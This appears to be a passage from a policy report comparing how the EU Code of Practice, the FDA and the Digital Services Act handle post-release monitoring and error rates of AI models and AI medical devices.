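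The Code of Practice commits its signatories to monitor their most powerful models after release. Its examples of monitoring include user feedback, reporting channels and privacy-preserving analysis of logs, but not random sampling. Signatories may describe a risk in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk in advance, with a safety margin, and must, where necessary, restrict or withdraw a model that fails them. These criteria resemble a tolerated rate, but they mostly concern what a model can do, not how often it makes mistakes. The Code also focuses on large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so errors like wrong dates are well outside its scope.

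Signatories send full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The reports include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but these come from tests, not real use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can withdraw from the Code at any time. It would still have to comply with the AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

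The US FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, which would not be binding even if finalised, advises that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency hopes to finalise the guidance within 12 months and to draft separate advice on generative AI.

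The FDA can impose stricter conditions on particular products. For example, it can approve a plan that lets a manufacturer make certain updates without a new application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that such a plan includes performance requirements, but these apply to the planned changes, not to every year of ordinary use.

The FDA has asked manufacturers and others which performance measures they use and what should trigger a response, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that some companies and trade groups want the agency to rely on existing quality controls, including complaint handling. Relying on them would avoid duplicate paperwork, but complaints miss most small errors.

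In August 2026, the FDA (2026) requested comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the agency's idea of assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Neither measure includes how often the device is wrong, so a device that makes frequent small errors could count as low risk.

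For now, the FDA is paying for better measurement instead of requiring it. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a contract to use a million examinations to develop a panel of LLM judges for AI-written radiology reports. On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and gave no timetable.

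A legal duty to publish error rates would have a precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools. The Act doesn't prescribe how to calculate these indicators, so a similar rule for AI assistants would have to specify which outputs to sample and what counts as an error.
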